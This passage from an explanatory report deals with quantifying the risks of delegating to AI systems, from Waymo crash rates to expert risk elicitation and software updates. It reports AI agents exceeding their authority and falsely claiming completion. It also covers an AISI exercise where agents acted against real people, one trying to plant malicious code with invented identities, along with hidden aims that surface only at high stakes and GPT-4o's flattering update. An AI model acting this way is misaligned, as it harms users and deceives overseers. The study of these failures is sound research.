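These totals come from the company, but it publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the analysis. The methods also went through peer review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied them to the first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, sorting the crashes into eleven types. Suspected serious injuries were 85 percent lower than the human benchmark and crashes with pedestrians were 92 percent lower, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

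The reductions vary by type of crash. In the newer data, Waymo counts 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 for Waymo and about 169 for human drivers. A car has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the vehicle in front. Smart Cities Dive describes a separate study that found Waymo's cars were 91 percent less likely than human drivers to hit another vehicle from behind, but only 40 percent less likely to be hit from behind.

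A human benchmark needs several corrections before the comparison is fair. People don't report every crash to the police, while companies like Waymo must report even slight contact to the federal government. The government estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate to include them. It leaves freeways out of the human data and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles, so comparing Waymo's cars with a rate per crash would make them look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

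The correction for unreported injuries, at least, doesn't explain Waymo's lower crash rate. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 74 percent lower.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

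With 64 crashes, Waymo's true rate could be between about 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles from chance alone. The researchers' judgment about which crashes count as reportable adds some uncertainty, but they would have had to miss two thirds of the reportable crashes for Waymo's rate to equal that of human drivers. The results for single cities are less certain. IIHS found a rate 35 percent lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where it had little data. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in San Francisco, but it counts only injury crashes and uses a benchmark adjusted for the streets its cars use. Anyone who quotes a single percentage for Waymo's safety should therefore say which crashes it covers.

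The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two other limits to the IIHS study. During the study period, Waymo didn't use freeways, where 22 percent of the crashes that human drivers report to the police happen. Its cars also often travel empty, so there are fewer people inside to get hurt. Empty cars should affect airbag deployments less, and those show about the same reduction as injuries do.

The choice of benchmark matters too. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or in old cars without modern safety features. Waymo chose this average to measure the effect of its cars on the status quo, and it accepts that sober drivers, drivers of new cars and professional drivers would also be useful comparisons. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful taxi driver can't assume that she is 82 percent less likely to be hurt in the Waymo. Waymo also lacks the data to adjust for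 time of day, which affects crash rates.

The 95 percent reduction doesn't show whether deaths alone fell, because that category combines deaths with serious injuries. The published figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Chance can't explain a gap that large, even though three is a small number. The 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from roughly 85 to 99 percent.

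Deaths are much rarer. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were the same, it would still have a 5 percent chance of no deaths and a 20 percent chance of one or none, so even one death would leave it unclear whether Waymo is safer. The national rate is also a poor benchmark here because it includes freeways and country roads, and it counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes.

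The amount of additional driving needed depends on how much safer the cars are. If they cut deaths by 95 percent, 275 million miles would give about an 86 percent chance of showing some improvement. If they only halve deaths, an 80 percent chance would take around 2.4 billion miles. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but nobody can yet reliably estimate its size.

### Harm counts for AI agents

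The IIHS researchers also found 70 crashes they considered reportable that involved other companies' cars: 50 for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for the rest. They couldn't calculate crash rates for these companies because only Waymo's mileage was available (Carrier Management, 2026). Without mileage, we can't tell whether Zoox's 10 crashes are a better record than Waymo's 89.

Reports of harm from AI agents often lack a count of the tasks the agents attempted. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. They used a language model to find posts in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't want, for instance by exceeding its authority or falsely claiming to have finished. The model identified 4,367 such posts, or 2.7 percent. This is a share of posts, so it doesn't show how often agents fail at tasks. A user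 may post about a single failure after a thousand successful tasks, or never post at all.

Mittal and colleagues say that such reports don't reliably show how common failures are. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. Estimates of delegation risk based on complaints may therefore miss the most severe harms most often. To calculate an incident rate per task, a developer would need to record how many tasks its agents perform and also look for harms that no user reported.

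In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published incident counts along with the total number of attempts. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models made 122 attempts at a challenge on a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the attempts, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

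AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing 17 with 2 exaggerates the evidence, because several actions could come from one run. The 19 actions came from ten runs. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
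| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the runs were independent, this would be fairly good evidence that Mythos 5 was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misbehave in this exercise. The 95 percent interval for the difference would be about 3 to 33 percentage points, and two equally risky models would produce a gap this large only about 2 percent of the time.

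But the runs were not independent. AISI says that the 19 cases came mainly from one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. One agent publicly offered to work with others on the same challenge and left instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them, so one agent's misconduct could have led to several of the nine runs. If only five of the nine had arisen independently, the comparison would be 5 in 43 against 1 in 35, and chance could easily explain the gap.

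The clean record of the other five models is weaker evidence than it looks. They had fewer than nine runs each on average, and a model that gets through nine runs without an incident could still have a true rate as high as 28 percent. (For so few runs, the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is more accurate than 3/n.)

The counts also apply only to an unusual set-up. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. This may have encouraged it to do so, although agents sometimes misbehaved without the error. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents realised that they were acting on real people, and it says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The 21 percent therefore can't be used to estimate how often Mythos 5 would do something similar in an office with its usual safeguards in place. The runs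 do show that the behaviour is possible, which a principal couldn't have learned from clean runs, however many there were.

Comparing the two models requires independent runs more than it requires a larger exercise. If their true rates were 21 and 3 percent, about 47 independent runs of each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and AISI already had 43 and 35. Planning for more would be wise, because a gap that attracts attention is often larger than the true one. For the runs to be independent, each agent would have to start from a clean environment, with no access to anything earlier agents left behind.

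## How are harms that have not yet happened given numbers?

A principal can count faulty releases in a test, but breaches are too rare to count this way, and some harms have never happened. The usual alternative is to break the harm into steps, estimate what the existing data allow, ask experts to estimate the rest, and multiply the estimates.

SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation, has published one of the first detailed attempts to estimate harms that have not yet happened. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine models of cyberattacks by people who use AI. The models cover harm from misuse, but the same method could be applied to harm from a delegate's own errors or aims.

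### One model, step by step

Human experts worked on only one of the nine models, the one that covers ransomware attacks on small companies. In its scenario, a gang of about ten people with around $1 million to spend breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public web application. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands about $100,000.

Murray and colleagues then split the yearly harm into four factors:

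**Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success**

To succeed, the gang has to get in, run its own code, gain wider permissions, move to other machines and so on. The list of steps comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. One failed step ends the attack, so the probability of success is a product, in which each step's probability assumes that the step before it succeeded:

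**P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …**

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 gangs each attempt 10 attacks a year. An attack has eight steps that must all succeed, each with an 80 percent chance, and a successful attack costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is then about $84 million a year. If AI raises each step's chance of success to 90 percent and changes nothing else, the expected harm rises to about $215 million a year.

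The modellers first estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. This baseline comes from crime statistics, security firms' reports and past cases, and one specialist reviews it. The data are limited because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often hide successful attacks. AI's marginal risk is the increase over this baseline.

To estimate that increase, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. They asked each expert to imagine that attackers had an AI system that could do every task up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate each factor in that case. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence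 that the truth lay between those two values. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The nine answered alone, discussed their answers online and then answered again, which is called a Delphi study.

In the last step, the modellers fit a probability distribution to each answer and combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together, then repeats the process many times. Because all the values in one draw come from the same expert, the results correctly include some very high totals from anyone who is pessimistic about every factor.

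According to the human experts' estimates, AI with the abilities of October 2025 raises the expected harm from this kind of ransomware, and AI that could do every benchmark task would raise it much further. The average lies above the middle half of the simulated values, so a minority of very high values accounts for much of it. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

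### How far the experts disagreed

The nine experts agreed more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. A probability can't exceed 100 percent, but an expert can multiply the number of attackers by any amount. The experts also disagreed more about quantities when the imagined AI could do harder tasks.

Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when his or her best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. They may still be right, since the whole group could be far from the truth. Other answers look like mistakes: one expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task on a benchmark.

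Small disagreements between experts grow when a model multiplies their estimates. In the invented example, an expert who gives each step 90 percent gets a total 2.6 times as high as one who gives each step 80 percent. If each of the four main factors could be three times too high or too low, the total could be off by a factor of about 9 when the errors are independent and 81 when they all go in the same direction.

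For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then looked for implausible values. Only the ransomware model has estimates from both human experts and Claude. Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70 percent lower, and the resulting increases in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places. Nobody knows which set is closer to the truth, but human experts might have given much higher figures for the other eight models.

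In seven of the nine scenarios, AI with the abilities of October 2025 increased the expected harm. In the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, it appeared to reduce the harm. Claude's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found that Claude often replaced highly skewed baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Cutting off a long tail of high values lowers the average even if the typical value stays the same, so part of the apparent reduction comes from the change in the ranges' shape.

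### Two groups, one benchmark

An earlier pilot shows how such disagreements arise. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed at a single step, developing and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25 percent without AI. The experts estimated 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time, and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could do the hardest Cybench tasks.

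The organisers had divided the experts into two groups, which discussed the tasks separately. The table gives the answers for a task that took the fastest human team about four hours.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group more impressed by the benchmark | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group more sceptical of it | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. The average of all five final answers is 48 percent, but no expert's answer was within six points of that, so a report that gave only the average would describe a view no expert held. The sample is also very small, and the study had already excluded two other experts who misread the question.

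The impressed group argued that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI system that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a lot. The sceptics replied that real malware development involves many connected problems, whereas each puzzle is self-contained. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles wouldn't settle the disagreement. They recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

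### Bands instead of points

Another response to disagreement is to ask for less precise estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. An assessor lists an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, and traces how each could lead to harm. The assessor then puts the likelihood and severity of each harm into broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A software tool combines the results into a report card.

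When there are no data, bands represent the uncertainty better than a point estimate does, but they are too coarse for comparing A and B. Suppose one band covers breach rates from 1 to 10 per million tasks and another covers costs from $1 million to $10 million per breach. Both delegates fall into both bands, so each has an expected loss from breaches of between $1 and $100 per task. An assessor could use the bands to distinguish A from a system that causes a hundred times as many breaches, but not from B.

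### Ready-made estimates

A principal with no experts to ask can start from other people's estimates. The *Estimates Registry* in Ozzie Gooen's Delegation Risk Framework collects probability distributions for failure rates, damages and the effects of safeguards. Each estimate is meant to have a source and a confidence label. "High" means that the estimate rests on substantial data or expert consensus, "medium" that it is reasonable but uncertain, "low" that it is an educated guess or an extrapolation, and "speculative" that it is a placeholder "not yet suitable for decisions". The registry describes its estimates as "hypotheses to be tested".

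The default failure rates are priors, meaning starting values for a component that has no track record. *Risk Calculator* recommends these, without giving data to support them:

| Component | Default distribution | Average chance of harm per month | Median damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | beta(1, 100) | 1% | $100 |
| Narrow machine learning | beta(3, 100) | 3% | $500 |
| General language model | beta(8, 80) | 9% | $1,000 |
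| AI agent | beta(15, 60) | 20% | $2,000 |

A beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability. The default for an agent, beta(15, 60), carries as much weight as 75 months of observation with harm in 15 of them, although nobody made those observations. If a principal watched her agent for five years without any harm, the updated estimate of the probability of harm would still be 11 percent a month. The defaults also can't rank A and B, because both are agents and start with the same figures.

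A more basic problem is that the calculator multiplies a sampled probability by a sampled damage, so its range describes uncertainty about the average monthly loss, not variation from month to month. In its sample calculation, three harm modes have monthly probabilities of about 5, 1 and 8 percent. The simulation gives an expected loss of $222 a month, a 95th percentile of $557 and a 93.4 percent chance of staying within a $500 budget. The page describes that 95th percentile as a bad month, expected one month in twenty. But with these inputs, about 87 percent of months would have no loss, and about 10 percent would exceed the budget. The one-in-twenty month would cost at least about $1,100, about twice the published figure.

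If a principal does consult experts, the Delegation Risk Framework's *Expert Elicitation Guide* suggests asking questions whose answers someone could check. "What's the probability this AI will fail?" is too vague. A better question is how many of 1,000 customer queries over the next year will produce a false answer that the customer acts on. The guide also warns that experts' 90 percent ranges contain the true value only 50 to 70 percent of the time, and recommends making them 1.5 times as wide. That isn't wide enough if the errors follow a bell curve. A range that is right 70 percent of the time would have to be 1.6 times as wide to be right 90 percent of the time, and one that is right half the time would have to be 2.4 times as wide.

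### What if nobody knows the cost of a breach?

In the invented comparison, a breach has so far cost exactly $5 million. If it costs C dollars instead, the delegation risk per task is:

**A: $10 + C/1,000,000**

**B: $5 + 2C/1,000,000**

As before, A and B tie if a breach costs $5 million, B is safer if it costs less, and A is safer if it costs more. Suppose the principal's best guess is $5 million. She represents her uncertainty with a lognormal distribution (the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve) that has a median of $5 million and a log-standard deviation of 1. This gives a 90 percent chance that a breach costs between about $1 million and $26 million.

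Each system now has a 50 percent chance of being the safer one, but B has the higher expected loss, because costs can rise much further above $5 million than they can fall below it. The average cost of a breach is $5 million × e^0.5, or $8.2 million, so the expected loss is about $18.2 per task with A and $21.5 with B. Choosing B would save at most $5 per task, if breaches cost nothing, but would add $21 per task if a breach cost $26 million.

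| Log-standard deviation of the cost | A: expected loss per task | B: expected loss per task | Chance that B is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exactly $5 million) | $15.0 | $15.0 | Tie |
| 0.5 | $15.7 | $16.3 | 50% |
| 1 | $18.2 | $21.5 | 50% |
| 2 | $46.9 | $78.9 | 50% |

The case for A gets stronger as the principal knows less about the cost, even if her best guess stays the same. If she had entered only that guess, she would have called the systems equal. But the log-standard deviation is also a judgment, and raising it from 1 to 2 more than doubles both systems' expected losses. An expert who can give a sensible estimate of the typical cost may have little idea how bad the worst cases are. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own models and suggest estimating extreme damages separately.

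The principal can also use the distribution to work out how much to pay for better information. If she could learn the true cost before choosing, she would use B if it was below $5 million and A otherwise. Her expected loss would fall from $18.24 to $17.05 per task. At 1,000 tasks a month, knowing the true cost is worth about $1,200 a month to her, which would justify a cheap survey of past breaches but not a large research project.

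### What cancels in a comparison

A comparison can be more reliable than the figures that go into it. Because the cost of a breach is uncertain, the 90 percent range for delegation risk is $11 to $36 per task for A and $7 to $57 for B. The range for B's risk divided by A's is narrower, from 0.63 to 1.58, and the ratio stays between 0.5 and 2 whatever a breach costs. For breaches alone, the ratio is exactly 2, because the same cost multiplies both systems' risks and cancels out.

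The same thing happens when SaferAI's models express risk as a multiple of the baseline. If the modellers assume twice as many gangs as really exist, both with and without AI, the multiple stays the same. Murray and colleagues therefore consider their results more useful for relative comparisons than as absolute figures. But the errors didn't cancel in the two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce harm, because the baseline ranges and the AI estimates came from different procedures with different errors.

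How much cancels depends on how far the two errors move together. Suppose the principal's best guess is that B's breach rate is twice A's, and that each rate could be ten times higher or lower, with 90 percent confidence. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of each rate, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the ratio is:

**σ × √(2(1 − ρ))**

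| Correlation between the errors | 90% range for B's rate divided by A's | Chance that B's rate is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exactly 2 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 to 5.6 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 20 | 69% |
| 0 | 0.08 to 52 | 64% |

The ratio is more certain than the separate rates only if the correlation is above 0.5. A high correlation is plausible when the main unknown is outside both systems, such as how many attackers will target the principal's company. It is much less plausible when the main unknown is inside the systems, because learning that A has a flaw in how it handles passwords may reveal nothing about B.

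Some shared unknowns add the same amount to both risks instead of multiplying them, so they cancel in the difference between the risks but not in the ratio. If a faulty database adds the same unknown loss to every task, whichever delegate does it, A is still safer by an average of $3.24 per task, but the ratio gets closer to 1 as that loss grows.

### Hidden aims

Defection risk is the hardest part of delegation risk to estimate. An employer can look up how often people in a given job commit fraud, but there is no comparable base rate for AI systems with hidden aims. Tests give only partial evidence. The UK AI Security Institute saw agents take unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 attempts, but only in one unusual exercise. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites evidence that models keep up deceptive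 behaviour 85 percent of the time, but adds that experts still don't know when a model would begin to deceive.

Engineers estimate the reliability of hardware from random failures, such as a component breaking because of radiation. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that this method doesn't suit software, whose failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and can be removed only by changing the design or its documentation. Machine learning adds a difficulty, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so inspecting the design won't reveal a hidden aim.

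Systematic failures matter especially when a principal runs many copies of one model. Suppose she runs 100 copies, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing from her in a given year. The table compares copies that go wrong independently with copies that share one aim and either all act on it or none do.

| | Independent copies | Copies with a shared aim |
|---|---|---|
| Expected thefts per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
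| Chance of any theft in a year | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Thefts in a year when any occur | Usually 1 | 100 |

The delegation risk is the same in both columns if every theft costs the same, but that assumption is doubtful. Ninety-nine honest copies might catch one thief, but if the copies that check the work share the thief's aim, nobody may notice until the money is gone. Expected shortfall would show part of this difference, but only if the model included the shared failure.

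Shared aims also weaken the evidence from a clean record. If 100 independent copies go a year without stealing, that counts as 100 observations. If the copies share an aim, the year is closer to a single observation, and a principal who applied the rule of three to every task would be far too confident. The record is even weaker evidence if the model is waiting for an opportunity that hasn't yet come. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can find ways to fail that its designers never considered, so its failure rate may change over time.

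A small error in this term can reverse a comparison. With the uncertain breach cost, A is better than B by $3.24 per task, or about $39,000 a year at 1,000 tasks a month. If a successful defection would cost the principal $100 million, B becomes the safer choice once A's yearly chance of defecting is more than 0.04 percentage points higher than B's. No current test can measure a difference that small. If A and B come from different companies, we also have little reason to expect their unknown aims to cancel out.

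Comparing two configurations of one model is more reliable than comparing two different models, because the configurations probably have much the same underlying aims. But a safeguard that blocks some harmful actions in one configuration could still change how often those aims lead to harm.

### Invented precision

The strongest objection to all these numbers is that they look like measurements but are mostly guesses. Lohn argues that most of the uncertainty about catastrophic AI risk comes from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability doesn't show the difference. He imagines a six-sided die with three faces seen, one with a star and two blank. One could reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the share of stars among the faces seen. But only one of the six faces certainly has a star, and up to four might, because three are still unseen. Lohn calls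 1/6 the belief in a star and 4/6 its plausibility.

He applies the same idea to forecasts. An expert divides her confidence into C, certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N, certainty that it won't, and the rest, which is ignorance. A probability can be calculated from the first two:

**p = C / (C + N)**

In one study, a group worried about AI gave a 25 percent chance of an existential catastrophe, and a group of sceptics gave 0.1 percent, a 250-fold gap. Lohn shows that the two groups could agree about the evidence for a catastrophe (C = 0.0005 for both) and disagree only about the evidence against it (N = 0.0015 for the worried group and 0.4995 for the sceptics). Nobody asked either group the questions needed to test this explanation.

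This distinction would help when comparing systems for hidden aims. Suppose testers have found no sign of a hidden aim in A or B, but have examined A thoroughly and B hardly at all. If the examination justifies 60 percent certainty that A has no such aim, and there is no evidence about B, the belief in a hidden aim is zero for both systems, but its plausibility is 40 percent for A and 100 percent for B. Reporting only the belief would leave out this difference in plausibility, which is the best reason to prefer A.

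Lohn acknowledges that belief and plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that different rules for combining experts' estimates can give very different answers. If one expert is 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and another 20 percent, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2 percent for both belief and plausibility, while another gives a belief of 3 percent and a plausibility of 32 percent. A principal choosing a delegate would still need some way to turn such a range into a decision.

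Both critics accept some uses of numbers. Lohn accepts that cyber intrusions are common enough for statistics, which supports SaferAI's choice of subject. Khlaaf proposes multiplying the probability of a hazard by its severity, but only for a stated use and set of operating conditions. She objects to treating a general-purpose model as a machine part with one failure rate. A default rate for all AI agents is open to that objection, but SaferAI's models partly meet it, since each covers one kind of attack on one kind of target.

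The argument for explicit estimates is that other people can find the mistakes in them. Gooen's total for the research assistant left out $1,000, which any reader can see because he published every line of the sum. The malware pilot narrowed a vague disagreement about AI and crime to whether hacking puzzles resemble real work, which an experiment could help to settle. Asking experts for only the total harm might be no less accurate, but it would be harder to see why their answers differed.

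Nuclear engineers had a similar dispute. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full probabilistic study of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its estimates, and in 1979 the Commission withdrew part of its support. But the study had found that apparently minor failures contributed more to the risk than the major disasters regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident later in 1979 developed from such failures. Later studies used the same method with better estimates.

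That improvement depended on decades of operating experience. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the approach behind SaferAI's nine models, acknowledges that there is too little data on harm caused by AI to check such models properly. Without enough data, people can dispute an estimate but can't tell whether a revised one is better. Estimates of breach costs should improve as companies record more breaches, but estimates of hidden aims may not, because a system that conceals its aims well leaves the same record as one with no hidden aims. A principal who adds the two kinds of estimate should therefore also show the total without defection, and say how large a difference in defection risk would change her choice.

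## Does a safety comparison survive a new version?

AI companies replace their systems every few months. A principal who has just compared A with B may find that A's supplier has already updated it. She then has to decide how much of what she learned about the old version applies to the new one.

### Trust from a track record

Ozzie Gooen's Delegation Risk Framework has a rule for learning from experience, on a page called *Risk Dynamics*. The rule assumes that a delegate is either trustworthy or untrustworthy. A trustworthy delegate produces a good outcome on 95 percent of tasks, and an untrustworthy one on 30 percent. If π₀ is the principal's initial probability that the delegate is trustworthy, Bayes' theorem gives her probability after n good outcomes in a row:

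**πₙ = π₀ × 0.95ⁿ / [π₀ × 0.95ⁿ + (1 − π₀) × 0.3ⁿ]**

If she starts at 0.5, her trust rises to 0.76 after one good outcome and to about 0.997 after five (Gooen gives 0.998). A second formula turns trust into delegation risk:

**Delegation risk = E[damage] × (1 − πₙ) × P(bad outcome | untrustworthy)**

The risk in Gooen's formula falls to zero as trust approaches 1, which can't be right, because even a trustworthy delegate fails on 5 percent of tasks. The formula needs another term, E[damage] × πₙ × 0.05. If a bad outcome costs $5,000, the risk per task after five good outcomes is $11 without this term and $260 with it. With the term included, the risk stays at about $250 or more however long the record gets.

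The rule also doesn't account for how bad an outcome is. One bad outcome after five good ones lowers trust from 0.997 to 0.958, whether it was a faulty release or a data breach. And the rule can't distinguish A from B, since both fail on far fewer than 5 percent of tasks and would reach almost complete trust within ten tasks.

A delegate that behaves well until the stakes are high causes a different problem. Suppose the principal initially sees a 49 percent chance that her delegate is trustworthy, a 50 percent chance that it is untrustworthy, and a 1 percent chance that it is patient, meaning that it works as well as a trustworthy delegate on small tasks but steals from her on a large one. A long run of good outcomes on small tasks practically rules out the untrustworthy type. This raises the chance that the delegate is trustworthy to 98 percent, but it also doubles the chance that the delegate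 is patient, the most dangerous type, to 2 percent.

Gooen's *Risk Dynamics* lists the conditions under which a delegate benefits from deception, including giving up little by behaving well early on, gaining a lot by defecting late, and being unlikely to get caught once the principal has relaxed. But the updating formula doesn't account for these conditions. Gooen also suggests building trust through tasks with gradually rising stakes, though a patient delegate would pass every step until it defected.

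Even an accurate record describes only the system that produced it. Gooen proposes multiplying trust by (1 − decay rate) whenever a delegate's capabilities change, but he doesn't say what the rate should be. With a rate of 0.1, trust falls from 0.997 to 0.897, and the complete formula gives a risk of $584 per task. With a rate of 0.5, the risk is $1,880. The principal can't get the decay rate from her record, and the multiplication lowers trust even when the update has fixed a known fault.

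### What a replacement inherits

Engineers have the same problem when they replace the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) reports that under the standard IEC 61508, past good behaviour counts as evidence only for an identical system used under identical conditions. Under that rule, the record would no longer count after any update. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. The hard part is working out how much the old record should count for the new version.

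Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, answer this question for systems that either work or fail each time they are used. They assume the old and new systems have the same requirements and operating environment, and that the tests of the new system are independent and representative of real use. The assessor states her confidence, c, that the new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues then look for the highest expected failure rate consistent with what she has said.

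If she knows that the old system's failure rate is p and has not yet tested the new one, the highest expected rate is:

**1 − c × (1 − p)**

In the illustrative comparison, A produces a faulty release on 0.2 percent of tasks. If the principal is 90 percent confident that the updated A is no worse, the worst case is 10.2 percent, because the other 10 percent of her belief allows a version that fails every time. Testing quickly makes such a version implausible. After n tasks without a failure, the worst case is:

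**[c × p(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c) × z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [c × (1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c) × (1 − z)ⁿ]**

Here z is whichever failure rate above p makes the result largest. It must be high enough to raise the result but low enough that the system has a fair chance of passing the tests. For the updated A, 100 clean tasks lower the worst case to 0.24 percent. No number of clean tasks can lower it below 0.2 percent, because a system that is "no worse" than the old one may fail exactly as often.

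The old record would help the principal even more with breaches if it were long enough to establish the old A's breach rate, but that would take many millions of tasks, which she doesn't have. If she knew that the old A caused one breach in a million tasks, then 23,500 clean tasks with the new A would reduce the worst-case expected rate to about 2.7 in a million. Without the old record, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 128 in a million for the same test, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the first is an average and the second is a 95 percent bound.

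An assessor can claim a lower failure rate for the new system than for the old one if she also states how likely it is that the old system was much better than she can prove. In calculations by Littlewood and colleagues, this reduces the testing needed only when she is very confident that the new system is no worse. If she is certain, 100,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate of 26 in a million, whereas a standard calculation that ignores the old system needs 175,000. If she is 90 percent confident, 100,000 tests support only 114 in a million, which the standard calculation supports with about 40,000.

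Littlewood and colleagues show that treating what is known about the old system as the starting belief about the new one is too optimistic, even for an assessor who is certain that the new system is at least as good. In one of their examples, this approach gives a failure rate of about 9 in a million after 100,000 tests without a failure, while the worst case is 26 in a million. Passing tests normally raises confidence by ruling out very bad systems. But the developers of the new version may have fixed only the worst faults, leaving a mediocre system that is much harder to rule out by testing.

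Retrained AI models fit these assumptions poorly. A general-purpose model has no fixed requirements, and people give a better model harder work, so its environment changes too. Tests may not represent real use if the model detects that it is being tested. Confidence that a new version is no worse also needs a basis. One of the strongest that Salako and colleagues consider is adding an independent safety monitor that can stop the system, because the new system can then fail unsafely only where the old one would have. Putting an extra filter in front of an unchanged model comes close to this. Fixing known bugs gives weaker support because fixes sometimes introduce new faults, so an assessor should ask how often similar fixes have made things worse. Retraining differs from both because it can change a model's behaviour on any input.

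New models also tend to improve unevenly. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than its predecessor, Opus 5, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. So anyone claiming that a new model is no worse than the old one would have to make a separate claim for each harm mode, with its own level of confidence. When Littlewood and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no one who had quantified such confidence, even for conventional software.

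### The update that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that a new version can do better than the old one in a comparison and still be worse. OpenAI finished rolling out the update in ChatGPT on 25 April. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

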